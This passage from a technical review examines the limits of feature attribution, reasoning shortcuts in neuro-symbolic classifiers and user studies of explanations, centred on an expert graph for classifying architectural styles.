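Even when every combination can occur, a feature's positive contribution does not guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for all attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference examples. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

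An example with a single feature illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose a network's Baroque score depends only on the value for rounded arches. On one facade this value is 1.35 and the score is 0.5, and a slightly higher value would give a higher score. Completeness requires the contribution to equal 0.5 minus the average score over the reference facades. The contribution is therefore +0.2 if that average is 0.3 and −0.2 if it is 0.7, even though the network behaves the same way near 1.35 in both cases.

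Bilodeau and colleagues show that this freedom is complete. Choose an example, a feature, an interval around the feature's value, any behaviour within that interval and any number. Some network has precisely that behaviour and receives precisely that number as its contribution. Suppose someone sees only the contributions and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Any rule for deciding then satisfies

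specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity here is the rule's worst-case chance of recognising a network whose output rises, and specificity is the same for a network whose output falls. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule improves on guessing in the worst case.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the example, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the argument extends to features with more than a few distinct values. The reference examples must include values outside the interval. The class of models must also be flexible enough to take any piecewise linear shape there, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Linear models are not that flexible, and for them the attributions do recover the behaviour, so the theorem does not affect the regression in *Greybox XAI*. EXPLANet's second stage accepts continuous values, but it may be too small for the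 full result.

Even in a small model, a feature's slope and its contribution can have opposite signs. Suppose f(x) = ax² − x, and the reference values have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.75. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1, and the contribution, which is f(1) minus the average of f over the reference values, is (a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1. For a = 1, the slope is +1 and the contribution is −0.75. The signs disagree for every a between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31 percent of the time if a comes from a standard normal distribution. For a family of such curves, Bilodeau and colleagues put the share of wrong signs between a quarter and a half.

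A worst-case theorem leaves open whether attributions are more reliable on networks produced by ordinary training, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well attributions predicted whether the output was higher just above or just below a feature's value, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, plain gradients were sometimes much better. No method did well on images, but the features there were single pixels, so the result provides little evidence about attributions to parts.

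These tests also concern small changes to a feature, whereas the historians' table concerns whether a part is present. SHAP compares presence with absence, so it is closer to the historians' question. The sign of a SHAP value can still mislead, because SHAP also averages over combinations of parts other than the one in the photograph. Suppose a network gives Baroque a score of 0.1 with neither of two parts, 0.6 with only an arch, 0.7 with only a pediment and 0.5 with both. Adding the arch first raises the score by 0.5, and adding it second lowers the score by 0.2, so its SHAP value is the average, +0.15. Yet removing the arch from a facade that has both parts would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.7.

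An attribution penalty may make such mismatches more common. Training can lower the penalty by changing the scores for reference facades or unusual combinations, without changing the behaviour the historians care about.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding which behaviour matters and then measuring it by running the model repeatedly. In general this takes many runs. In their example, which has ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90 percent reliability, whether a 5 percent change in the features can move the output by more than 1 percent. Measurement is much easier for a classifier that receives a list of ones and zeros. With fourteen parts, a small second stage could score every possible list very quickly. One could then count how often adding a given part raises the score for a given style, without an attribution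 method, and could leave out any lists that historians consider impossible.

### Parts that mean something else

So far we have assumed that the names of the parts are accurate. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, study systems in which a neural network translates an image into named concepts and fixed rules derive a label from them. The training data usually include the correct labels but not the correct concepts. A reasoning shortcut assigns concepts to images in a way that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the concepts' intended meaning.

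In their main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. There are four situations: a clear road, a pedestrian, a red light, or both. The network has to report the clear road as clear, because the car should go. It may report each of the other three as any of those three, because the car stops regardless. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to translate situations into concepts. All 27 produce correct driving decisions, but 26 are shortcuts, including one that reports every pedestrian as a red light. That mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency.

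The same count works for any set of rules. Write g for the true concepts in an image, α(g) for the concepts that the network reports and R for the rules that turn concepts into a label. If each image determines its concepts and the concepts determine the label, the number of shortcuts that always translate the same true concepts in the same way is

Σ_α 1[R(α(g)) = R(g) for every g in the training data] − 1,

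where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The subtracted 1 is the correct translation.

More photographs of the same four situations would not lower the count. Marconato and colleagues confirmed this with networks that learned to add two handwritten digits from examples of every possible pair. Of the networks that reached nearly perfect accuracy, 83 to 100 percent had learned a shortcut, depending on the type of system. When the design forced the network to process each digit separately, none had learned one. The equivalent restriction in the driving example would let the pedestrian unit respond only to pedestrians and the red-light unit only to red lights, reducing the 27 translations to one. But this restriction assumes much of what one would want to establish about a network that takes a whole street scene as input.

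They also tested real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over ten runs:

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Labels for actions and concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Concept labels made the reported concepts much more accurate but the actions slightly less accurate. Judging the two systems only by their actions would therefore favor the one without labels, despite its less accurate concepts.

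*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, and the historians' graph has many. Parts with identical entries for all four styles are interchangeable:

| Linked to | Parts | Ways to assign the names |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic-Muslim | Horseshoe, lobed and flat arches | 6 |
| Gothic | Pointed, ogee and trefoil arches | 6 |
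| Renaissance | Triangular pediment, segmental pediment, serliana | 6 |
| Renaissance and Baroque | Rounded arch, lintelled doorway, porthole | 6 |
| Baroque | Broken pediment, solomonic column | 2 |

Suppose a part-based classifier calls every pointed arch an ogee arch and every ogee arch a pointed arch, and its second stage uses the swapped names consistently. Its predictions stay the same, and so does its SHAP GED, because the contributions move between two identical rows of the table. There are 6⁴ × 2 = 2,592 ways to assign the fourteen names without contradicting the graph, and only one is correct. This count leaves out shortcuts that merge several parts into one and shortcuts that depend on the photographs, such as a "pointed arch" unit that responds to the grey sky behind Gothic churches.

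More detailed knowledge would remove some of these symmetries. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues considered geometric rules, for example that an arch is probably higher than a column, but did not develop them. A rule that places pediments above columns would separate the two Baroque parts and halve the count to 1,296. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that breaking all such symmetries is necessary to exclude shortcuts but not sufficient. The overview also covers a theorem that a flexible network can have no label error and an arbitrarily large concept error if several combinations of concepts can lead to the same label.

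*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that networks trained with a penalty for breaking the rules have the same problem as systems with the rules built in. The argument also applies to attribution penalties, which constrain how a part called "pointed arch" affects the style but not what in the photograph counts as a pointed arch.

X-NeSyL is well protected against swapped names because its detector learns from boxes that experts drew around named parts. Without those labels, the detector could not have learned from the graph which of the three Gothic arches was which. The pathway units in biological networks have no comparable labels.

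### Predictions computed from the attributions

If attributions measured after training are unreliable guides, one alternative is to compute the prediction from them. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call an explanation aligned if the network itself produces the attributions π(x) and the prediction follows from

ŷ = g(π(x), z),

where x is the input, z is a list of features that people can interpret and g is a simple function. Their own networks, called PiNets, use a sum:

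ŷ = a + Σⱼ πⱼ(x) zⱼ.

This has the form of a linear model, except that the network computes new coefficients for every input. For a facade with a broken pediment and a horseshoe arch, it might set a to 0.1 and compute coefficients of 0.6 and −0.2 for Baroque. The score is then 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the terms of the sum are the explanation. Because this method uses no reference facades and has no missing features to fill in, it doesn't require a choice between the observational and interventional options or create impossible combinations.

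An expert graph would fit naturally into this design, although Lobet and Chiaromonte do not try it. If the network computed each coefficient as the historians' entry multiplied by a positive number, each part that is present would contribute with the expected sign in every image, including new ones, which an attribution penalty cannot guarantee.

Even with the guarantee, a correct sign could mean little, because each coefficient may depend on the whole photograph. A network could give "pointed arch" a Gothic coefficient of 0.9 when the sky is grey and 0.1 when it is blue. The contribution would always be positive, as the historians expect, and would describe exactly how the network arrived at the score, but most of the score would still depend on the sky. Removing the arch from the photograph might also change the coefficients of the other parts, so even an aligned contribution need not equal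 the effect of removing the part.

Lobet and Chiaromonte observed this kind of failure when they trained PiNets to detect triangles in simple images that also contained squares and circles, with the pixels as interpretable features. One version used a crude layer to produce the coefficients. It classified the images accurately and its explanations were aligned by construction, but they located the triangles barely better than chance. Versions whose layers preserved the spatial layout of the image did much better. Directly supervising the explanations with the correct regions for 25 training images, 3 percent of the total, improved them substantially without reducing accuracy.

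Alignment also gives no basis for choosing between classifiers A and B, because both are linear and therefore perfectly aligned. Their weights show that A relies on the pediment and B on the arch, which is useful to know, but the photographs give no reason to prefer either classifier.

The definition also requires features that people can interpret, which is a difficult requirement for a part-based classifier. Lobet and Chiaromonte criticise earlier networks that learned both their concepts and the coefficients, because they combine two black boxes. A list of parts from a detector raises the same concern. The regression in *Greybox XAI* is aligned with respect to its list of parts, but this does not show that the segmentation network found the right parts, or found them for the right reasons. A separate test is needed to check that, such as covering everything around a detected arch, and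 then the arch itself, to see which change makes the detection disappear.

### Scoring a network against its training graph

SHAP GED is also circular, because Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues compute it on test photographs that the network has not seen but compare the contributions with the same graph that guided SHAP-Backprop during training. A good score shows that the learned signs carry over to new photographs, not that they are correct. If the historians had overlooked a real link between trefoil arches and Renaissance, a network that copied the omission would score better than one that had learned the link from the photographs. A network trained on a table of random signs and scored against the same table might improve just as much.

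One independent test would withhold part of the graph from training. The network could be trained on the 44 entries for eleven parts and evaluated on the 12 entries for the other three. Withholding whole parts matters because correcting a part's effect on one style also changes its effect on the others. Better agreement on the withheld parts would suggest that the network had learned more than the signs it was given. A graph drawn up separately by other historians would help reveal mistakes in the original.

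Another test would be to paint out the broken pediment in each photograph of a Baroque facade and record whether the Baroque score falls, and how much more it falls than after an edit of the same size to blank wall. This tests the detector as well as the second stage and does not depend on SHAP, but it still relies on the historians to say which way the score should move.

Testing the historians' knowledge itself would require facades with only some of the parts that usually occur together, such as a building with a broken pediment and no trefoil arch. Classifiers A and B make different predictions for such facades. The label should come from building records, because an expert who judged the style by eye might apply the rules being tested.

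## Studies of how people judge and use the explanations

Explanations based on an expert graph can use names that historians already know, but only tests with people can show whether those explanations help anyone. Neither method built on the MonuMAI graph includes such a test. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues intended X-NeSyL for both end users and domain experts. They describe SHAP GED as a measure of how well the model's explanation matches that of its human audience, but in practice it compares the model's explanation with the graph.

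*Greybox XAI* makes the same substitution in its definitions. It requires a good explanation to be objective, meaning that most members of a given audience understand it in the same way. One could test this by asking people what an explanation means to them, but the formal definition counts an explanation as objective if it contains symbols or relationships, such as the names of parts. The paper argues that words such as "droopy ears" leave less to interpretation than a heat map over a rabbit's head, which is a reasonable assumption about readers but still an assumption.

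An explanation can help people in several ways, and each needs its own measurement:

| Outcome | What a researcher would ask about a facade |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | How convincing or satisfying is it? |
| Understanding the model | Which parts does the classifier use for Gothic, and in which direction? |
| Predicting the model | Which style will the classifier give this new facade? |
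| Making better decisions | Which style is this building, according to its records? |

For example, a historian might dislike being told that the classifier recognises Gothic churches by the grey sky, but would then know when to distrust it. The historian would prefer an explanation based on the pointed arches, but it would lead to worse predictions of what the classifier does under a blue sky.

The studies below are the closest evidence on these outcomes. None showed participants a network's signed contributions beside an expert graph, so applying their results to such explanations requires some extrapolation.

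### Ratings of explanations

The simplest studies ask people for their opinion. *GraphXAIN* (2024) presents a method for turning explanations of graph neural networks (networks that take a graph as input) into written narratives. Machine-learning researchers and practitioners rated these narratives and two other ways of presenting the explanations on five-point scales for trust, satisfaction and how convincing they were. These ratings measure how much people liked the explanations. The raters were also specialists in machine learning, whereas an expert graph is meant for specialists in its subject.

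Some studies explicitly instruct participants to judge plausibility. In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), participants saw a sentence from a film review, its sentiment, and several explanations drawn as graphs of words, and chose one or more as the best. The practice example was "is more of an ordeal than an amusement", and the instructions suggested the explanation that highlighted "ordeal", because that word mostly decides the sentiment. This is true of the sentence, but a network might have relied on "more than", and participants who followed the instructions would then have rejected the faithful explanation.

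*GRAFT: Auditing Graph Neural Networks via Global Feature Attribution* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026), which is unrelated to the plant benchmark of the same name, reports a larger set of ratings. Its method summarises which features a network uses for each class, such as the words that mark a research paper as being about reinforcement learning. It computes integrated gradients for ten varied examples of the class, averages their absolute values and passes the fifteen highest-scoring features to a language model, which writes a short rule. Because absolute values have no signs, the scores don't show whether a word counted for or against the class.

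Graduate students and collaborators rated 34 of these rules from 1 to 5. They saw the name of the class, its top five features and the rule. The average scores for accuracy and for usefulness in checking a model were:

| Dataset | Rules | Accuracy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo (products) | 8 | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Computers (products) | 10 | 4.59 | 4.46 |
| PubMed (research papers) | 3 | 4.57 | 4.38 |
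| Cora (research papers) | 7 | 4.48 | 4.23 |
| CiteSeer (research papers) | 6 | 4.38 | 4.17 |

The scores are high but, oddly, they may be higher for the datasets whose features raters could not understand. According to the notes on these results, the features in the first three datasets have anonymous labels, such as "word_42", while those in Cora and CiteSeer are real words. Another passage in the paper, however, describes the features of all five as readable. One explanation for the higher scores is that people compared each rule with the name of the class. The language model also had that name, and could probably have written a sensible description of reinforcement learning without any information about the network.

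The raters also agreed only about as often as chance would predict. Sahoo and Mishra emphasise that pairs of ratings were within one point of each other 86.9 percent of the time, but 93 percent of all ratings were 4 or 5. Two people picking scores at random in those proportions would both choose 4 or 5, and so be within a point of each other, about 86 percent of the time (0.93²). Measures of agreement that correct for chance were close to zero (0.08 and 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement).

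Sahoo and Mishra attribute this to the uniformly high quality of the rules, which leaves raters little to disagree about. But the numbers would look the same if the raters could not tell good rules from bad ones. Mixing in rules based on shuffled features would distinguish between these explanations, and Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that they did not include such a control.

Another experiment in the same paper provides better evidence about the network. The researchers added an artificial feature that nearly always accompanied one class, retrained the network and checked whether their method exposed the shortcut. The feature ranked among the top three in all eleven combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine. A rule that reported this shortcut would help anyone checking the model. But the human raters judged whether a rule correctly described the class, so a rule that accurately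 reported a shortcut would deserve a low score from them.

Concept explanations of images raise similar problems. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, present a system that finds the five internal units of an image classifier that matter most for a prediction. A language model names the visual pattern each unit responds to, explains its role and writes a summary. Twenty-one volunteers judged the explanations for eight randomly chosen photographs by answering "agree", "not sure" or "disagree":

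| Statement | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The description names a pattern common to the unit's example images | 78 | 11 |
| It identifies the highlighted area of the photograph | 61 | 26 |
| It is useful for understanding the prediction | 65 | 21 |
| The summary is helpful | 75 | 10 |
| The summary is more helpful than the separate descriptions | 33 | 33 |

Ninety-two percent of answers called the explanation of the most important unit useful, compared with 56 to 58 percent for the other four units. This is a reason to keep explanations short, although the study did not test shorter ones. It also did not compare the explanations with an alternative or give people a task, so the 75 percent who found the summary helpful may have felt that they understood the classifier without being able to predict its output.

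The follow-up figures suggest that some people found explanations useful without being satisfied that they were correct. People called the explanation useful in 65 percent of all answers. They agreed about the pattern in 78 percent, and in 72 percent of those they also agreed about the highlighted area, which is 56 percent of all answers. People who agreed about both called the explanation useful 89 percent of the time, which accounts for 50 percent of all answers. The other 15 points, nearly a quarter of the favourable answers, came from people who had not agreed that the description fitted both the example images and the photograph.

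### Predicting the model's output

A prediction test avoids these difficulties because the answer does not depend on anyone's opinion. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment with heat maps for an image classifier. The maps helped participants learn about some of the features the network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images. People can evidently know that a classifier responds to arches without knowing how it will weigh an arch against the rest of a facade.

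Explanations can make people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), participants studied five examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on seven new ones. Some saw explanations with the five examples, some saw none, and a control group saw heat maps that marked visually striking areas without regard to the classifier. The control group predicted worse than people who saw no explanation. The paper suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. This result also rules out that any explanation helps just by making people pay more attention.

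Researchers could adapt this kind of test to graphs. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), participants saw a graph of image patches, or one of two kinds of heat map, and then two new sets of patches from the same image. They chose the set they thought would give the classifier more confidence. For MonuMAI, researchers could show people how much each part of one facade contributed to a classifier's score, then ask which of two new lists of parts would receive the higher Baroque score. Unlike a rating, this would show whether people had understood the plus and minus signs, because someone who read "horseshoe arch, −0.25" as evidence for Baroque would choose the wrong list.

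### Reading an explanation and rewriting it

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured both ratings and predictions. They used decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about named features that leads to a prediction. A decision tree's vocabulary resembles that of an expert graph, but the tree also specifies thresholds and the order of the questions. The participants, 43 university students aged 19 to 30, had to predict a neural network's decisions about income, house prices and heart disease from four or five features.

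One group of 15 could only read a tree that summarised the network. A second group of 14 could rewrite the tree, after which the software rebuilt the network to match. A third group of 14 used CoExplain, which also let them ask for suggested improvements. Unlike the volunteers who edited concept graphs to improve an image classifier, these participants were themselves the subject of the test. For each of 20 cases per task, they predicted the network's decision without seeing the tree and then again with it. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions before and after they saw the tree:

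| Task | Read only | Rewrite | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6 → 77.1 | 80.6 → 87.5 | 81.4 → 91.9 |
| House price | 61.6 → 61.9 | 82.5 → 89.6 | 80.6 → 87.6 |
| Heart disease | 60.5 → 74.4 | 89.2 → 92.8 | 84.4 → 93.9 |

With the tree visible, both editing groups outperformed the reading group on every task, by 0.87 to 2.01 standard deviations (0.8 counts as a large effect). They also rated their own understanding of the network's decisions higher. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average rating was 1.69 for rewriting, 1.36 for CoExplain and 0.31 for reading.

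The reading group's results matter most for a historian who receives a finished explanation. Seeing the tree improved predictions by 10 to 14 points on two tasks but barely improved them on house prices. The trees had at most four levels and, across the study, matched the networks' decisions about 97 percent of the time. Anyone who traced each case through the tree should have been right nearly as often, but the readers were right in 62 to 77 percent of cases. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 percent.

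Participants' expectations probably interfered with their use of the tree. Before each task, they learned a set of guideline rules, but Chen and colleagues had deliberately trained the network on data with a different pattern. One reader complained that extra bedrooms lowered a house's predicted price when logically they should raise it. The tree accurately described a model that seemed unreasonable, and people apparently relied on their own beliefs about houses instead. Historians might likewise rely on their own beliefs when a faithful explanation contradicts their graph.

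Chen and colleagues attribute the editing groups' success to learning by producing material instead of reading it. A simpler explanation is that each editor was predicting a network rebuilt from rules they had just written, and needed only to remember those rules. This would account for the 81 to 89 percent that these groups achieved before seeing the tree. Editors also spent several extra minutes working on the tree. A study could isolate the benefit of writing by having a second person only read each edited network's tree, then comparing the two people's predictions.

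If this simpler explanation is right, there is reason to train a network to agree with an expert graph. Historians might find such a network easier to predict, even without seeing an explanation, because it would use the parts they expect. Researchers could test this by asking historians to predict the outputs of two classifiers, one trained with an attribution penalty and one without.

A model whose output people can predict may still be inaccurate. On new data of the kind used to train the original network, the unedited networks were 78.9 percent accurate, those edited with CoExplain 69.9 percent and those edited by hand 59.8 percent. On data that followed the guideline rules, the accuracies were 49.5, 75.7 and 71.4 percent respectively, though the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Editing therefore moved the networks towards what people had been told,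 which helped only where that knowledge applied. In a preliminary study with 14 students, most preferred rules that fitted their own reasoning even though the guideline rules were more accurate.

These accuracies are for the networks' predictions. The study did not test whether people judged incomes, prices or illnesses better with an explanation than without one, so it provides no evidence about how explanations affect people's decisions.

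In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) describe a system that explains an image classifier with a simple line drawing emphasising the relevant visual cues, such as a raised eyebrow in a surprised face. They report that people interpreted the drawings faster than heat maps, and that drawings of skin lesions better supported diagnosis by people without medical training.

But a drawing that helps a layperson reach the right diagnosis when the classifier is right could make a wrong diagnosis harder to doubt. The system adjusts the strokes until the drawing resembles both the photograph and the classifier's predicted label. If the classifier mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma, this process would pull the drawing towards a melanoma. Zhang and colleagues call their method a rationalisation and do not claim that it reproduces the network's internal workings.

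### The fire-door argument

Some professionals need explanations they can put on record and defend. Gronewald, Emrich and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs and Explainable AI as Complementary Resources for Urban Mining*, discuss auditors who inspect buildings before demolition and decide which components can be reused. They argue that a knowledge graph can make an explanation readable, plausible, sourced and open to challenge, which attributions alone cannot do. In their example, an object detector identifies a wooden door in an office building as a door with a confidence of 0.91, and a second classifier identifies it as a fire door with a confidence of 0.62.

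A heat map would highlight three areas of the photograph. The graph links these areas to the door's seal, the surface of its leaf and its hardware, so the auditor can read the explanation in the terms the official report requires. The graph also records which components are parts of larger ones, and the system adds up the parts' attributions to get a value for the whole. If the contributions are signed, the sum could hide a conflict between the seal and the hardware, because opposite values would cancel, as they do in P-NET's rankings.

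The auditor then asks why the door has a low predicted reuse value. Software can search for changes that would raise the value, but some of them make no sense. The graph records that the door is in a fire-resistant wall, which rules out replacing its core with a material that isn't fire-rated. Replacing glued hinges with bolted ones is still possible and would make direct reuse feasible. This filter makes the suggestions plausible as building work, but it does not test whether the basis for the network's prediction was sound.

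Next, the system labels each claim with its status and the strength of its evidence. It marks the claim that the door is fire-resistant as assumed, with a score of 0.68, so the auditor inspects the seal and finds that it blocks only smoke. The auditor rejects the fire-door classification and challenges the graph's link between this type of hardware and fire doors. The record includes the correction, the auditor's name and the reason, and the case becomes evidence for revising the graph.

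The disputed link is a "typical of" relation, like those in the MonuMAI graph. In this example, the auditor can point to the individual statement that led to the error, and a historian could likewise challenge the link between flat arches and Hispanic-Muslim buildings. A SHAP GED score, such as a distance of 0.55, does not identify a specific claim to dispute.

Gronewald and colleagues describe their paper as a position paper and leave tests with auditors to future work. Their example shows why those tests are necessary. The auditor copies the explanation into the description of the door before anyone has examined the seal. The later inspection happens only because the classifier's score is a moderate 0.68. If the classifier had been just as wrong but had scored 0.95, the auditor might have moved on to the next door, leaving a false entry in the file that was readable and properly sourced.

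### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when one should have rejected it. Gronewald and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy when people had no way to check the explanations. Expert vocabulary could add to this problem because it makes a wrong answer sound like a specialist's conclusion.

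Suppose a classifier has learned the historians' graph perfectly, but the detector mistakes the triangular pediment of a Renaissance facade for a broken one. The classifier then raises the Baroque score and lowers the Renaissance score. Both contributions have the right sign for a broken pediment, so the misattribution is zero and the graph comparison shows no wrong link. The explanation would be "Baroque, because of the broken pediment", which matches the standard textbook reason.

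The wording of an explanation can make a detection mistake harder to notice. *Greybox XAI* generates sentences of the form "the image represents this style because these parts are present", even if the segmentation network has reported a part that is not there. "The detector found a broken pediment with a confidence of 0.6" would be more accurate and would encourage readers to check it. *Greybox XAI* can also outline each detected part on the photograph, so a historian can check the detection. The outline is much less useful to a tourist who does not know what a broken pediment looks like.

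Language models can also make dubious evidence sound reasonable. In one example from Kůr and colleagues, a unit that responds to wooden sticks was the third most important reason for classifying a photograph as a cheeseburger. The unit had responded to the French fries. The generated text supports the prediction by saying that fries resemble sticks and often accompany cheeseburgers. Both statements are true, but a reader might overlook the problem that the classifier relies partly on the side dish. The language model's instructions include a category for concepts unrelated to the prediction, but fries are related to cheeseburgers, so they don't fall into it.

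People may also defer to software that offers to improve their reasoning. In the study by Chen and colleagues, participants accepted about 90 percent of CoExplain's suggested edits. One wrote a rule that used age, saw the software repeatedly remove it and decided to follow the software. Accepting the edits may have been sensible, since they generally raised accuracy on the training data. To measure overreliance, the researchers would have had to include some suggestions they knew were harmful.

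Average accuracy can conceal the problem. Imagine 100 facades, each either Renaissance or Baroque, and a classifier that is right about 90 of them. The figures below are invented to show what could happen when people receive an explanation along with the prediction:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people accept (of 90) | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong predictions that people reject (of 10) | 5 | 1 |
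| Correct final answers (of 100) | 77 | 82 |

The explanation raises the number of correct answers from 77 to 82, which would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But people now catch only one of the classifier's ten mistakes, down from five. They accept nearly every prediction, and would have had 90 correct answers if they had left every decision to the classifier. When a wrong prediction has serious consequences, as with the fire door, losing those four corrections could outweigh accepting nine more correct predictions.

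A study of MonuMAI explanations should therefore measure how often people accept right and wrong predictions separately, and include enough misdetected parts to make the figure for wrong predictions meaningful. If explanations raised the acceptance of wrong predictions from 50 to 70 percent, the study would need about 90 independent judgements of wrong predictions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. It would need more if each person made several judgements, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

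The comparison groups could see the prediction alone, a heat map, the classifier's actual contributions or the same contributions with the part names shuffled. Historians should reject many of the shuffled explanations, such as one that attributes a Baroque prediction to a pointed arch. If people without training in architecture accepted the shuffled explanations as readily as the real ones, they would be trusting the technical vocabulary regardless of its content.
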